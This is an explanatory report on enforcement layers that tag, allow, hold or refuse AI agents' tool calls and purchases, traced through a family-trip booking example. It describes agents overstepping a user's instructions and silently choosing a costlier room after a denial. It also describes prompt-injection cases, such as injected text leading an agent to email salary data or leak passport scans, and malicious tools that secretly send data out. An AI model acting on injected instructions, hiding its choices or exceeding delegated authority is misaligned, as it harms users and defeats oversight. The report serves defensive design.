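# Risk-tagging and enforcement layers between AI agent developers and commercial transactions

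## What does an enforcement layer between an agent and a purchase do?

An enforcement layer is software that intercepts an AI agent's proposed action before it takes effect and allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. An agent is an AI system that works on a user's task through software tools, for example by searching a site, filling in a form, sending a message or submitting a payment. In a purchase, the layer sits between the agent and the shops, banks and card networks that complete the sale.

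AI agents have only recently gained the ability to spend money. In June 2026 Visa linked its card network to ChatGPT so that the chatbot could buy goods as well as recommend them (Los Angeles Times, *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping*, 2026). In November OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay with a payment token that replaces the user's card number and can carry limits on amount, merchant or time. Programs also pay other programs, for example through x402, a protocol that builds payment into ordinary web requests. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 75 million x402 transactions in a recent 30-day period.

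As a running example, suppose a user asks an agent to book a family trip for at most $2,000 and to buy nothing non-refundable without asking. The agent proposes to search fares, buy refundable tickets for $640, book a non-refundable hotel for $410, and send the family's passport details to an unfamiliar site. The search commits the user to nothing, and the tickets respect both instructions. The hotel brings the total to $1,050, which is within budget, but the agent must ask before booking it. Sending the passport details spends no money, so a spending limit wouldn't prevent it, but it may be the hardest of the four actions to undo.

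### From proposal to record

In the hotel example, the language model inside the agent cannot book a room by itself. It outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a function, with the hotel, the dates and the price of $410 as arguments. The call has no effect outside the model until a program runs it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program for running agents that is designed around this separation. The model proposes a call, and the program determines whether it runs.

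To intercept the call, the layer has to sit between the agent and its tools, often as a gateway, a server that every tool call must pass through. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for such systems, lists as advantages that the developer changes little more than the address to which the agent sends its calls, and that calls fail instead of bypassing the gateway if it breaks down. But the gateway does not cover shell commands, or web requests that bypass the tool protocol, so an agent with a command line could still book the same room unless the operator also controls the network.

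The layer then attaches a risk tag, a machine-readable label or score for the kind or degree of harm the action could cause. For the hotel, the tag might mark a $410 payment that the user cannot recover. The tool call includes the price but may not include the cancellation terms, and the tag can easily be wrong if nobody supplies them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists other relevant facts: the authority the user delegated, the value of the action, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the instruction came from the user or from something the agent read.

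The layer then applies its policy, the rules that turn the action and its tag into a decision. Ordinary access control either allows or denies an action. A layer for agents adds a third outcome, review, which holds the action until a person approves or rejects it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) includes a fourth, modifying the request, which here might mean substituting a refundable rate. Under the user's instructions, the hotel booking goes to review, provided someone has written that rule. In Agentao, a valid call that matches no rule goes ahead unless the tool's own settings require confirmation, so a hotel tool without that setting could book the room without asking anyone.

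If the user approves, the layer releases the call and an ordinary card payment begins. The hotel's payment firm submits the charge through the card network to the user's bank, which approves or declines it, so the purchase can still fail after the layer allows it. If the user rejects the hotel, Agentao sends the model a message that the call was cancelled, and the agent can look for another room.

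Either way, the layer keeps a record. Agentao's design specifies a decision event for every attempted call, plus events for the start and end of each call that runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also calls for storing the person's decision with the agent's proposal. In the hotel example, that record would let the user or the bank check later whether anyone approved the non-refundable rate.

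The passport message may have a different outcome if the unfamiliar site contains text telling the agent to submit passport details at once. This is prompt injection, in which text in a web page, file or message causes an agent to follow someone else's instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar case through a hypothetical layer. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a request to email salary information to an outside address. Without recognising the text as malicious, the layer refuses both the salary lookup and the email because the user delegated neither action and the request came from an untrusted source. A travel layer would need a finer rule, since airlines have legitimate reasons to ask for passport details.

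### The component that decides and the component that blocks

To refuse a purchase, an enforcement layer has to decide against it and then stop it. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, assigns these jobs to two components. A policy decision point computes the decision from the applicable policies, and a policy enforcement point carries it out. Card payments already split the jobs this way, with the issuer approving or declining a charge and the merchant's checkout completing or stopping the sale.

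The component that tags a purchase and the component that blocks it can belong to different companies. For example, a specialist firm might receive a proposed hotel booking from the agent developer's software, tag it and return the answer "hold". If the developer's software doesn't act on that answer, the booking goes through. A firm that only returns tags or verdicts is giving advice, and whether that advice is binding depends on who controls the blocking component.

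The position of that component also limits what information the decision can use. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions, from a check beside the model to a check inside the service that finally acts, and find that checks nearer the model consistently have more of the task's context but less power to stop the action. In the trip example, software beside the model has the instruction about non-refundable bookings, but the agent may be able to bypass it. The issuer can decline the $410 charge but has little reason to, because an ordinary card charge does not include the user's instruction. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points. That seems right for purchases, although each extra check could also block a legitimate booking.

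### The parties, and who may run the layer

| Party | Part in the purchase | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| User | Sets the task and its limits | Any action held for review |
| Agent developer | Builds the agent and offers it to users | Tool calls inside its own product |
| Deploying business | Puts the agent to work for its customers, as a travel site might | Calls that pass through its systems |
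| Layer operator | Runs the enforcement layer | Whatever the other parties route through it |
| Merchant | Sells the tickets or the room | Orders at its own checkout |
| Payment service provider | Processes payments on the merchant's behalf | Payments it handles |
| Card network | Carries charges between the two sides and sets rules for both | Charges on its network |
| Issuer | Gave the user the card or account | Charges to that card or account |

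One company can fill several of these roles. A developer may deploy its own agent, or a travel site may build an agent on a model it rents from someone else. Most of the other parties could also act as the layer operator, and several have begun to.

Under Visa's arrangement with OpenAI, users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, while Visa handles fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (card payments reversed after a dispute), according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*. Visa also requires companies that let users order through agents to register, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. Visa therefore sets part of the policy but leaves much of the blocking to the agent platform.

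GoCardless, a bank payment provider, kept more of the control itself. Its *What we learned building the UK’s first agentic bank payment* (2026) describes a live charity donation that a donor set up through a chat agent. The donor typed bank details into a form that GoCardless hosts inside the chat, and the agent received only status updates such as "payer confirmed". The flow stops if either of two security tokens is missing or invalid. GoCardless chose not to give businesses a code package to run themselves, because that would have made them responsible for securing each session.

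American Express, which issues cards and runs a network, proposes to check even earlier. Its Intent Intelligence framework, published on 13 October 2026, compares a purchase with the merchant, budget and other limits the customer approved, and makes those limits available to the issuer before the agent pays. The framework had no live integrations when it was published, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026).

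One reason to use an independent operator is incentives. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI companies may hesitate to let users restrict activities that earn the companies money, such as financial transactions. An independent operator does not have that particular conflict, but it still depends on the developer to send it the calls and enough context to judge them.

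### What the click supplied

Online checkout developed around a person clicking a button. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) points out that a click on "Buy" at a trusted site implicitly supplies both authentication and intent, indicating who is paying and that they mean to pay. The click also comes after the merchant, price and refund terms appear on the screen. Shoppers often don't read those terms, but the person paying has at least had the chance to.

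Jiang and colleagues note that when an agent makes a purchase, the user may authorise the task before anyone has settled the merchant or the terms. Every later step can then be valid by itself while the whole transaction departs from what the user authorised. In the hotel booking, the card and the hotel are genuine and the price is correct, but the user never agreed to lose the money if the family cancels.

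A budget alone does not show which choices a shopper has authorized. In an example from PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept*, a shopper asks for a vacation under $3,000. The agent can pick the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip across several charges, and often no record separates the shopper's choices from the agent's. Agents can also make plain mistakes. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes a hypothetical agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and another that books Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas.

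AP2, an open protocol for agent payments, is designed to address three questions: whether the user authorised this particular purchase, whether the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable if it does not. It does this with mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user authorised an agent to buy or pay. An enforcement layer can use these records, but it also has to handle actions that involve no payment, such as the passport message.

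### Training, monitoring and fraud screening

Developers also train models to follow instructions and ignore injected text. Chan and colleagues compare this work to driver training, and systems outside the agent to traffic lights and camera-enforced speed limits, which roads also need. Surapani and colleagues likewise consider training a useful first filter that reduces the number of bad proposals, but say it can't be the only control, because a trained model complies only with some probability and produces no evidence of a policy decision. Even a small failure rate matters when an attacker can try again. If an injection works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts works is about 64%.

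This argument is stronger for layers that apply fixed rules than for layers that rely on a model to judge intent. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* proposes using a model for requests that clear rules cannot settle. A layer that uses a model this way is still harder for the agent to bypass than an instruction in the agent's own prompt, but the model's judgment can also fail sometimes.

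Monitoring after the fact can show that the agent booked the hotel, but it cannot recover the $410. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives four conditions for enforcing a rule before execution: the event must be observable in advance, the rule must be definite enough to apply, the interruption must be tolerable, and later review must come too late. "Ask before buying anything non-refundable" meets these conditions if the layer receives the cancellation terms. "Choose a hotel the children will like" does not, and is better handled through feedback afterwards. In a note that Payment Expert (2026) quotes, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) identifies the main risk of agent payments as letting adaptive systems make irreversible payments without proper controls, rather than the systems' probabilistic reasoning.

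Fraud screening acts before money moves, so it is the easiest of the three to confuse with an enforcement layer. It mainly looks for signs that a payment is stolen, fake or automated abuse, and the hotel booking shows no sign of being stolen or fake. Traditional fraud models also depend on human behavioural patterns and become ineffective when agents initiate the transactions, according to the IMF, as quoted by Incode, a company that sells identity checks. OpenAI has warned that fraud systems may also flag legitimate agent purchases, and a retailer that tuned its defences to stop automated checkout now has to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones, as Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports.

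Card disputes have a similar gap. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, told the Los Angeles Times that the network would keep asking whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He said the new difficulty arises when both did their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem." For example, a user wants a hotel and the hotel charges the right price, but the agent accepts a non-refundable rate.

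## How does an action get its risk tag?

An enforcement layer can pause the non-refundable hotel booking only if the risk tag reflects the cancellation terms. The tag might come from the developer who wrote the booking tool, the company that sends the payment details, a language model that reads the proposed tool call, or tests of what the tool does when it runs. None of these sources covers everything that matters in a purchase.

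### What a tag can record

For a purchase, the most useful facts are whether the action changes anything, whether anyone can undo it, how much it costs, who receives the money or data, and how sensitive the data is. The four actions in the trip example differ on nearly all of them.

| Action | Changes anything? | Can anyone undo it? | Amount | Recipient | Sensitivity of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
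| Search fares | No | Nothing to undo | None | Fare site | Low (cities and dates) |
| Buy refundable tickets | Yes | Yes, until the refund deadline | $640 | Airline | Moderate (names and itinerary) |
| Book non-refundable hotel | Yes | No | $410 | Hotel | Moderate (names and dates of stay) |
| Send passport details | Yes, a stranger now has a copy | No | None | Unfamiliar site | High |

Some systems combine these facts into one number. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) uses five levels, from 1 for read-only tools to 5 for large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe privacy loss. Irreversible actions are level 4, so the hotel would be a 4, while the passport message could be a 3, 4 or 5 depending on how severe the labeller thinks the privacy loss is. A single level is easy to write rules for, but you can't tell from a 4 whether the user stands to lose $410 or control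 of a passport number.

Even "can anyone undo it?" combines several questions. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) separates whether an action can be reversed from whether it is safe to repeat. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but the file is still gone. A user can cancel a refundable hotel booking, but an agent that retries after a timeout may book two rooms. Whether an action can be reversed may also change with time, since a ticket that is refundable when it is bought may not be on the day of departure.

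### Tags written by tool developers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A server offers the tools, and a host (the application the user works in) forwards the agent's calls to them. Since the revision of 26 March 2025, a server's developer has been able to attach four true-or-false annotations to each tool. The last column below shows how they might apply to a hotel-booking tool.

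| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | Hotel-booking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive, as opposed to additive | true | Unclear |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | false, unless the hotel rejects duplicates |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open range of outside parties | true | true |

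The default values are the most cautious ones, so a host should treat a tool without annotations as one that may do irreversible damage. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog gives an example of how a host might use each hint: skip confirmation for a read-only tool, warn the user before running a destructive one, retry an idempotent one after a failure, and check an open-world tool's output for untrusted content.

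The hotel tool's `destructiveHint` is unclear because the blog advises developers to set it to false for additive operations. A booking adds a reservation and deletes nothing, so an honest developer could mark it non-destructive even though the payment can't be recovered. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) uses a broader definition of "destructive" that includes moving money. A layer needs to determine which definition the developer used before it treats a non-destructive tool as safe to pay with.

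The annotations also describe a tool as a whole, but much of the risk in a purchase depends on the particular call. A booking tool has the same four annotation values whether it books a refundable room for $90 or a non-refundable suite for $4,000. None of the annotations records the price, the merchant or the sensitivity of the data.

MCP requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a malicious server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files. When the annotations were first proposed, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The specification calls all annotations hints and leaves each client to decide how much weight to give them. An enforcement layer can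 accept an untrusted server's "destructive" tag with little risk, but if it accepts a "read-only" tag, it may skip the check that would have caught the harm.

The blog lists five proposals for new annotations or related features. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote one on trust and data sensitivity after running into gaps in production, and it comes closest to covering the passport message. Another would add a broad set of annotations for governance and user experience, and the other three would add single fields named `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. The Model Context Protocol Tool Annotations Interest Group now has six proposals under discussion. It is also considering annotations that change between calls, which could let a hotel tool report the terms of a particular rate. The group can only make recommendations, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change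 to the annotations in the 28 July revision.

The blog distinguishes hints, which are still useful if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which are useful only if they are true. It recommends putting contracts in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. A "refundable" annotation may belong there rather than among the hints, because a layer that releases $410 because of it needs it to be true.

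### Missing and false tags

In July 2026 Trofimov and Novikov asked every remote server in the official MCP registry for its list of tools, and 4,838 servers returned a total of 98,291 tools. About 74% of the tools had at least one annotation, but a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in all four annotation fields for each. Of the remaining tools, 47.2% had no annotations. Only 3.1% of all tools were marked as capable of a destructive change. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports a lower rate of annotation in another collection, where 325 of 1,856 tools, or about 18%, had annotations.

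Destructive tags are rare partly because many destructive tools lack them. Yao and colleagues examined the source code of tools in a sample of 1,000 repositories from the registry. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive tag nor any confirmation step on the server. The 95% interval is wide, from 43% to 88%, but even the low end is a large share.

Hosts are supposed to treat an untagged tool as destructive, but in practice most ignore this default. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts and developer kits, and in 39 of them a destructive tag made no difference. They also paired 25 applications with a sample of destructive tools and found that 60.7% of the pairings ran with no enforced human approval. They calculated that this share would fall to 5.4% if every host asked the user before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. The tools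 in that 5.4% are marked as one or the other, in some cases perhaps because their developers define "destructive" more narrowly than the researchers do. The figure is at least 10.6% when the calculation covers all 41 hosts and includes destructive tools that the automated search missed.

On these numbers, false tags are currently a smaller problem than missing tags that hosts ignore. That could change if hosts began to rely on annotations, because a malicious server could then use a false tag to avoid the confirmation.

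Tool descriptions are unreliable too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code across 19,200 tools and found mismatches in 9.93%. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. In one illustration, a tool described as a weather lookup also saves the city to the user's history, updates a profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may mean no harm, but if a layer tags the tool from its description, the tag won't reflect that the tool shares where the family is going.

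Operators who want to notice when a tag changes must keep their own copies of the tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 72,606 version records in the MCP registry and found no tool definitions, because the registry has no field for them.

### Tags attached to a payment

A tag for a single payment can include the amount and the merchant, which MCP's annotations cannot. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a standard for purchases through agents, attaches such information to its delegate-payment request. OpenAI and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* repository lists the standard as still in beta, with 17 April 2026 as its latest stable version.

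OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* explains how the request works in ChatGPT. When a user checks out, OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment service provider with an allowance and a list of risk signals. The provider returns a single-use payment token, which OpenAI forwards to the merchant to complete the order.

The allowance sets the limits on the token. For the hotel, it would look roughly like this:

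| Allowance field | Value for the hotel | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `reason` | `one_time` | The only value allowed so far |
| `max_amount` | 41000 | The most the merchant can charge, in cents |
| `currency` | `usd` | Currency of the charge |
| `merchant_id` | The hotel's identifier | The only merchant that may use the token |
| `checkout_session_id` | The booking's identifier | Ties the token to this checkout |
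| `expires_at` | A date and time | When the token stops working |

These fields limit the payment as well as describe it, so the hotel could not use the token to charge $500. The risk signals instead record a judgement about the payment. Each has a type, a whole-number score and an action, which is `authorized`, `manual_review` or `blocked`. The only type in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* reference is `card_testing`, fraud in which criminals try stolen card numbers to see which still work.

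The reference does not define a scale for the score. One of its examples pairs a score of 10 with `authorized`, while an example in Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* documentation pairs the same score with `blocked`. These are only sample values, but a provider cannot interpret a real score without knowing how the sender calculated it.

The action is also defined differently in the two documents, as the recommended action in the ACP reference and as the action taken in OpenAI's version. Under the ACP definition, `manual_review` would be a request for the provider to hold the payment. Under OpenAI's, it would mean that someone had already sent the payment for review, and the provider might reasonably let it through. Checkout.com, a payment provider, describes the signals as information from the platform that supports fraud decisions. Adyen, another provider, requires the action field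 and lists the same three values but does not explain which meaning applies. Adyen requires the protocol version dated 29 September 2025, while Checkout.com defaults to the one dated 30 January 2026.

The hotel request could correctly have a low card-testing score and the action `authorized`, but it has no standard field for refund terms. The sender could add them to the `metadata` field, which accepts any labels, but the provider would have to know to look there. The passport message involves no payment, so it would not produce a delegate-payment request.

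### Tags assigned by a language model

A language model can tag tools that nobody has annotated, and it can read the details of each call. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a scorer that receives the tool's name, a shortened version of the arguments and some extracted features, and returns a risk level, a score from 0 to 1 and a reason. Scores up to 0.3 are low risk, and scores above 0.85 are critical. For the hotel, the model could recognise a non-refundable rate if the arguments mention it, but it couldn't do so reliably if they don't or if the shortening removes the cancellation terms.

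The labels can be fairly accurate when models can read a tool's source code. Yao and colleagues gave two models the source code of each tool, and the models agreed 89% of the time on whether the tool was destructive. Human annotators agreed with the final labels for 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. The other five labels were too cautious, such as one that treated renaming a project as destructive. Labels based only on names and descriptions would probably be less accurate, because tools' descriptions often don't match their code.

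Even with the code available, the answer can depend on how the question is worded. When Shi and colleagues asked a model whether a description was consistent with the code, it caught only 47% of the real mismatches. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it caught all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false. Asking both ways, with a further query to settle disagreements, caught 97% with few false reports. However, the checker had already flagged half of the tools in that test, a much larger share than in the full collection. With the same error rates, the catch rate across the full collection would be closer to 83%.

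Another approach predicts an action's risk from the internal activity of the agent's model just before it acts. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a small classifier trained to do this for GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. The classifier predicted whether the next tool call was low, medium or high risk, and was right for 90.3% of 987 calls. But most calls were low-risk, and the correct predictions included 818 low-risk calls and only 24 medium-risk ones. Medium-risk calls were also harder to separate from the rest, which is a problem for a purchase layer because an ordinary refundable booking is probably medium-risk. An outside operator could not use this method with a model whose internals it cannot see.

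### Tags checked against behaviour

A more direct way to check a tag is to run the tool and watch what it does. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, describe a system that gathers four kinds of evidence, each more expensive than the one before:

1. **Descriptions**, including package information and documentation, which the system treats as untrusted.
2. **System-call traces**, which record the tool reading files, starting programs or connecting to the network.
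3. **Test runs** against imitation outside services, which record what data the tool reads, what it sends and what it changes.
4. **Source code**, when available, which can reveal behaviour that the test runs did not trigger.

ToolGuardian turns this evidence into short structured facts, such as "this tool has network access" or "this tool contacted the network without declaring it". It then applies logical rules to those facts to decide whether to admit the tool, admit it with restrictions or a warning, or reject it. Because the rules are separate from the evidence, an operator can change them without retesting every tool.

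Ravindran and Deochake tested the system on eight benign tools and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools. The variants kept the original descriptions but secretly did things like send database records to an outside server. The table shows the logical rules' results as evidence accumulated.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Benign tools rejected (of 8) | Benign tools restricted (of 8) |
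|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Plus system-call traces | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Plus test runs | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Plus source code | 7 | 2 | 6 |

With descriptions alone, the system rejected as many benign tools as malicious ones. Traces removed those false rejections, and test runs caught one more malicious tool, bringing accuracy to 88%. That figure includes restricted benign tools as correctly handled, and the system restricted every benign tool it admitted. Source code helped catch a seventh malicious tool but also led the system to reject two benign ones. One was a terminal controller that could run programs and capture the screen, which are dangerous abilities but also the tool's purpose. Sixteen tools are too few to estimate error rates for a real marketplace, but the comparison shows that a description alone is weak evidence of whether a tool is safe.

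Testing would suit the passport risk well, since a test run could reveal that a form-filling tool also sends the details somewhere else. It would help much less with the hotel, because a test run against an imitation hotel cannot reveal the cancellation terms of a real room, which change from one offer to the next. The layer has to get those terms from the hotel or the booking site at the time of purchase. A language model could then interpret the wording. The tool developer's annotation would add little beyond the fact that the tool makes bookings.

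A tag can also come from someone other than the tool's developer. *POLAR* (2026) uses a hand-written catalogue that records whether each tool's changes can be reversed, and checks it before a call runs. This avoids relying on the developer's word, but someone has to write and update an entry for every tool.

### When the tag depends on what else the agent does

The passport message would deserve a milder tag if the agent had just bought international tickets and the airline's own site asked for the details. If the agent sends the same details because of an instruction on a hotel review page, the message is dangerous. The tool and the data are the same in both cases, so the tag must depend on who receives the data and what led the agent to send it.

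Other actions become risky only in combination. The agent might open the family's passport scans to check the expiry dates and message a hotel to ask about late check-in. Each action is harmless alone, but together they give the agent private data and a way to send it out. A hidden instruction in the hotel's reply could then make it leak the scans. Simon Willison, a software developer, calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". According to the MCP blog, risk is therefore a property of the whole session, since users often combine tools from several servers that have no information about one another.

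ToolGuardian handles such cases by tracking the order of actions. In one example, an agent reads database records with one benign tool and updates a project on GitHub, a code-hosting site, with another. The task permits both steps, but the system blocks the sequence because sensitive data could flow from the database to an outside service. It classified all 20 of its test scenarios correctly, although Ravindran and Deochake note that they designed the scenarios alongside the rules. They also tested a simpler version that used ordinary program code instead of logical rules. Without the rules about combinations, it handled all 12 single-action scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step ones.

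Payments can combine in the same way. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time to save a few seconds. Each booking is within the budget, but together they exceed it by €100. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user is left with a ticket for a cancelled trip. To catch this, the layer would have to count bookings still in progress as well as money already spent.

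## How does the layer choose between allowing, asking a person and refusing?

Once the hotel booking has a risk tag, the layer needs a rule that turns the tag into a decision. Jin and colleagues write this step in Agentao as a function with four inputs and three possible results:

*D*(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, prompt or deny

"Prompt" is Agentao's word for review. For the hotel, the tool is the booking function, and the arguments include the dates and the $410 price. The state is the information the program has at that moment, which could include the $640 already spent on tickets. Because the state is an input, the same call can get different answers at different times. A $410 hotel fits a $2,000 budget after $640 of spending but not after $1,700.

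Each rule in the policy has conditions on the tool's name, the arguments and the state, plus a result. For example, the user's instruction about non-refundable bookings could become a rule that returns "prompt" whenever the tool books hotels and the arguments mark the rate as non-refundable.

### Which rule wins

Several rules can match the same call, so the order in which the layer checks them matters. Agentao uses this order:

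1. Deny the call if it breaks a hard safety prohibition.
2. Deny it if the session is read-only and the tool can change something.
3. Deny it if it matches a restriction set for this particular run.
4. Otherwise, follow the first matching rule from the user or the host application.
5. If there is none, follow the first matching rule of the current permission mode, a preset for how much freedom the agent has.
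6. If no rule matches, prompt if the tool requires confirmation, and allow the call if it doesn't.

Because the layer checks prohibitions first, a broad permission further down cannot override them. A host could allow all messages to travel companies and still have a hard prohibition on sending passport numbers to unknown sites. Order also matters within step 4. If "allow bookings under $500" comes before "ask about non-refundable bookings", the $410 hotel matches the first rule and the layer allows it without asking a person.

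Other designs treat unmatched calls and conflicts differently. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also puts prohibitions first and permissions second, but sends all remaining calls to a person. That is a safer default for purchases than Agentao's, but it interrupts people more often. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it. One policy might let the agent pay a certain vendor up to 100 USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar. Permissions are easy to add under this rule, but a separate policy against non-refundable bookings would have no effect if another policy allowed the payment. The user would have to write the restriction into every policy that could cover a hotel booking.

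Asking a person also works only if someone is available to answer. Jin and colleagues describe an agent that runs on a schedule with nobody present, so the host has to decide in advance what the agent may do. The same problem arises with an agent that watches fares overnight, and a good fare may be gone by the time the user wakes up.

### Policies written in advance and policies written for each task

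People can write one policy for every task, then read, test and correct it before any money moves. Such a fixed policy suits an agent with a narrow job, such as booking rooms for one travel site, better than a general-purpose agent. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that sends money, which an agent needs to refund someone but not to summarise an inbox. A fixed policy either permits the tool in both tasks, which leaves the inbox task open to theft, or forbids it in both, which prevents the refund.

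Sapien, a policy engine from Google, writes a new policy for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model generates the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. Its input includes no web pages or emails, so text injected into them cannot influence the policy. While the agent works, Sapien checks every proposed tool call against the policy, mostly with ordinary code.

These policies can depend on what the agent has already done. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices, and can then pay only Acme and only an amount on that list. A similar policy for the family trip might let the agent book only a hotel from its search results, at the price shown there.

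When Sapien denies a call, it tells the agent which argument failed which check, and the agent can try something else. Tiffany and colleagues chose this over asking users because frequent questions would shift the work of enforcement onto them. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent gets corrective feedback and a person gets an alert only after the agent runs out of retries.

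This choice doesn't quite fit the hotel booking. The user asked the agent to check before booking a non-refundable room, and an agent that receives a denial may pick a more expensive refundable one without telling the user. A purchase layer would therefore need a second policy for human confirmation. Tiffany and colleagues leave confirmation to a separate policy that runs after Sapien, because they say the need for it depends on irreversibility and the user's tolerance for risk.

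The tests of Sapien used two benchmarks. AgentDojo has short tasks in simulated workplace, Slack, travel and banking settings, and Toolathlon has longer tasks across 32 applications. The AgentDojo ranges below cover four models, and the Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash only.

| Measure | AgentDojo (97 tasks) | Toolathlon (108 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility compared with no policy | 1 to 5 fewer tasks completed | Within 4% |
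| Attacks ruled out by Sapien | 93.2–95.2% of 949 | 64.6% of 212 |
| Attacks ruled out by a list of allowed tools | 82.7–86.8% of 949 | 32.4% of 212 |
| Recovery after a denial | 31% of denied calls led to an allowed one | 84% resolved within one retry |
| Average time to write the policy | 43–100 seconds | 148 seconds |

The attack figures are a worst case because Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The Toolathlon result is probably the better guide to purchases, because its attacks misuse tools that the task itself needs. An attacker who wants the family to book a fraudulent hotel needs the same booking tool as the family's own task. On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien permitted depended on the meaning of text, such as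 a file or message, and code cannot easily check meaning.

Returning the denial to the agent worked much better on Toolathlon than on AgentDojo. AgentDojo's denials mostly blocked the action that the task required, such as changing a scheduled payment, and there was no other way to do it. Of the 20 task runs with a denial, 11 failed. In one of Sapien's errors, the policy required "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", a mismatch the user could have settled in seconds.

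### Limits on totals

Suppose a user sets a limit of $200 per payment, and the agent makes ten payments of $190. The check correctly passes every payment, but the user has spent $1,900. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe the same problem with three $90 office purchases that each pass a $100 limit but together break a daily limit of $250. They point out that a more accurate check on each purchase would not help, because no single purchase contains the total.

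The layer therefore needs a second limit, on total spending over a period, and a running total to compare with it. *Provable Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a company agent that may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. In the $190 example, a daily limit of $500 would stop the third payment because it would bring the total to $570.

That total is hard to keep correct when payments overlap. Say the agent has made one $190 payment and then submits two more at the same moment. The layer checks each against the $190 already spent, finds that it would bring the total to $380, and allows both. The user has again spent $570. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorisation, because the fact that justified the decision has changed by the time the payment happens. The €900 flight and €700 hotel that Trofimov and Novikov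 describe went wrong in a similar way.

One remedy is to reserve the money before the payment starts, as *Provable Compliance* does, so that the next check counts it as spent. *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for access to online services, calculates daily spending from payments that have settled or been used for access. Abandoned requests therefore don't use up the budget, but a total based only on completed payments would miss those still in progress.

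Human review lengthens the time between the check and the payment. A user may take an hour to approve the hotel, and the agent may spend the rest of the budget on other things while it waits. Peng and Wu's system either holds the money while the person decides or checks the budget again after the approval. The price can also change. If the layer checks a $195 room and the site adds a $30 fee at checkout, the payment will exceed the $200 limit unless the layer checks the final amount.

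The layer must also identify whose spending to add up. Kurady and colleagues warn that a total is wrong if one person's activity is split across several accounts. Two agents using different cards for the same family could each stay within a limit while the family's combined spending exceeds it.

### Weighing the costs

Some actions match no clear rule, and for these the layer can compare the expected cost of each choice. The simple version below is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses five quantities:

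- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if it is wrong.
- *r* is the cost of a review.
- *d* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches.
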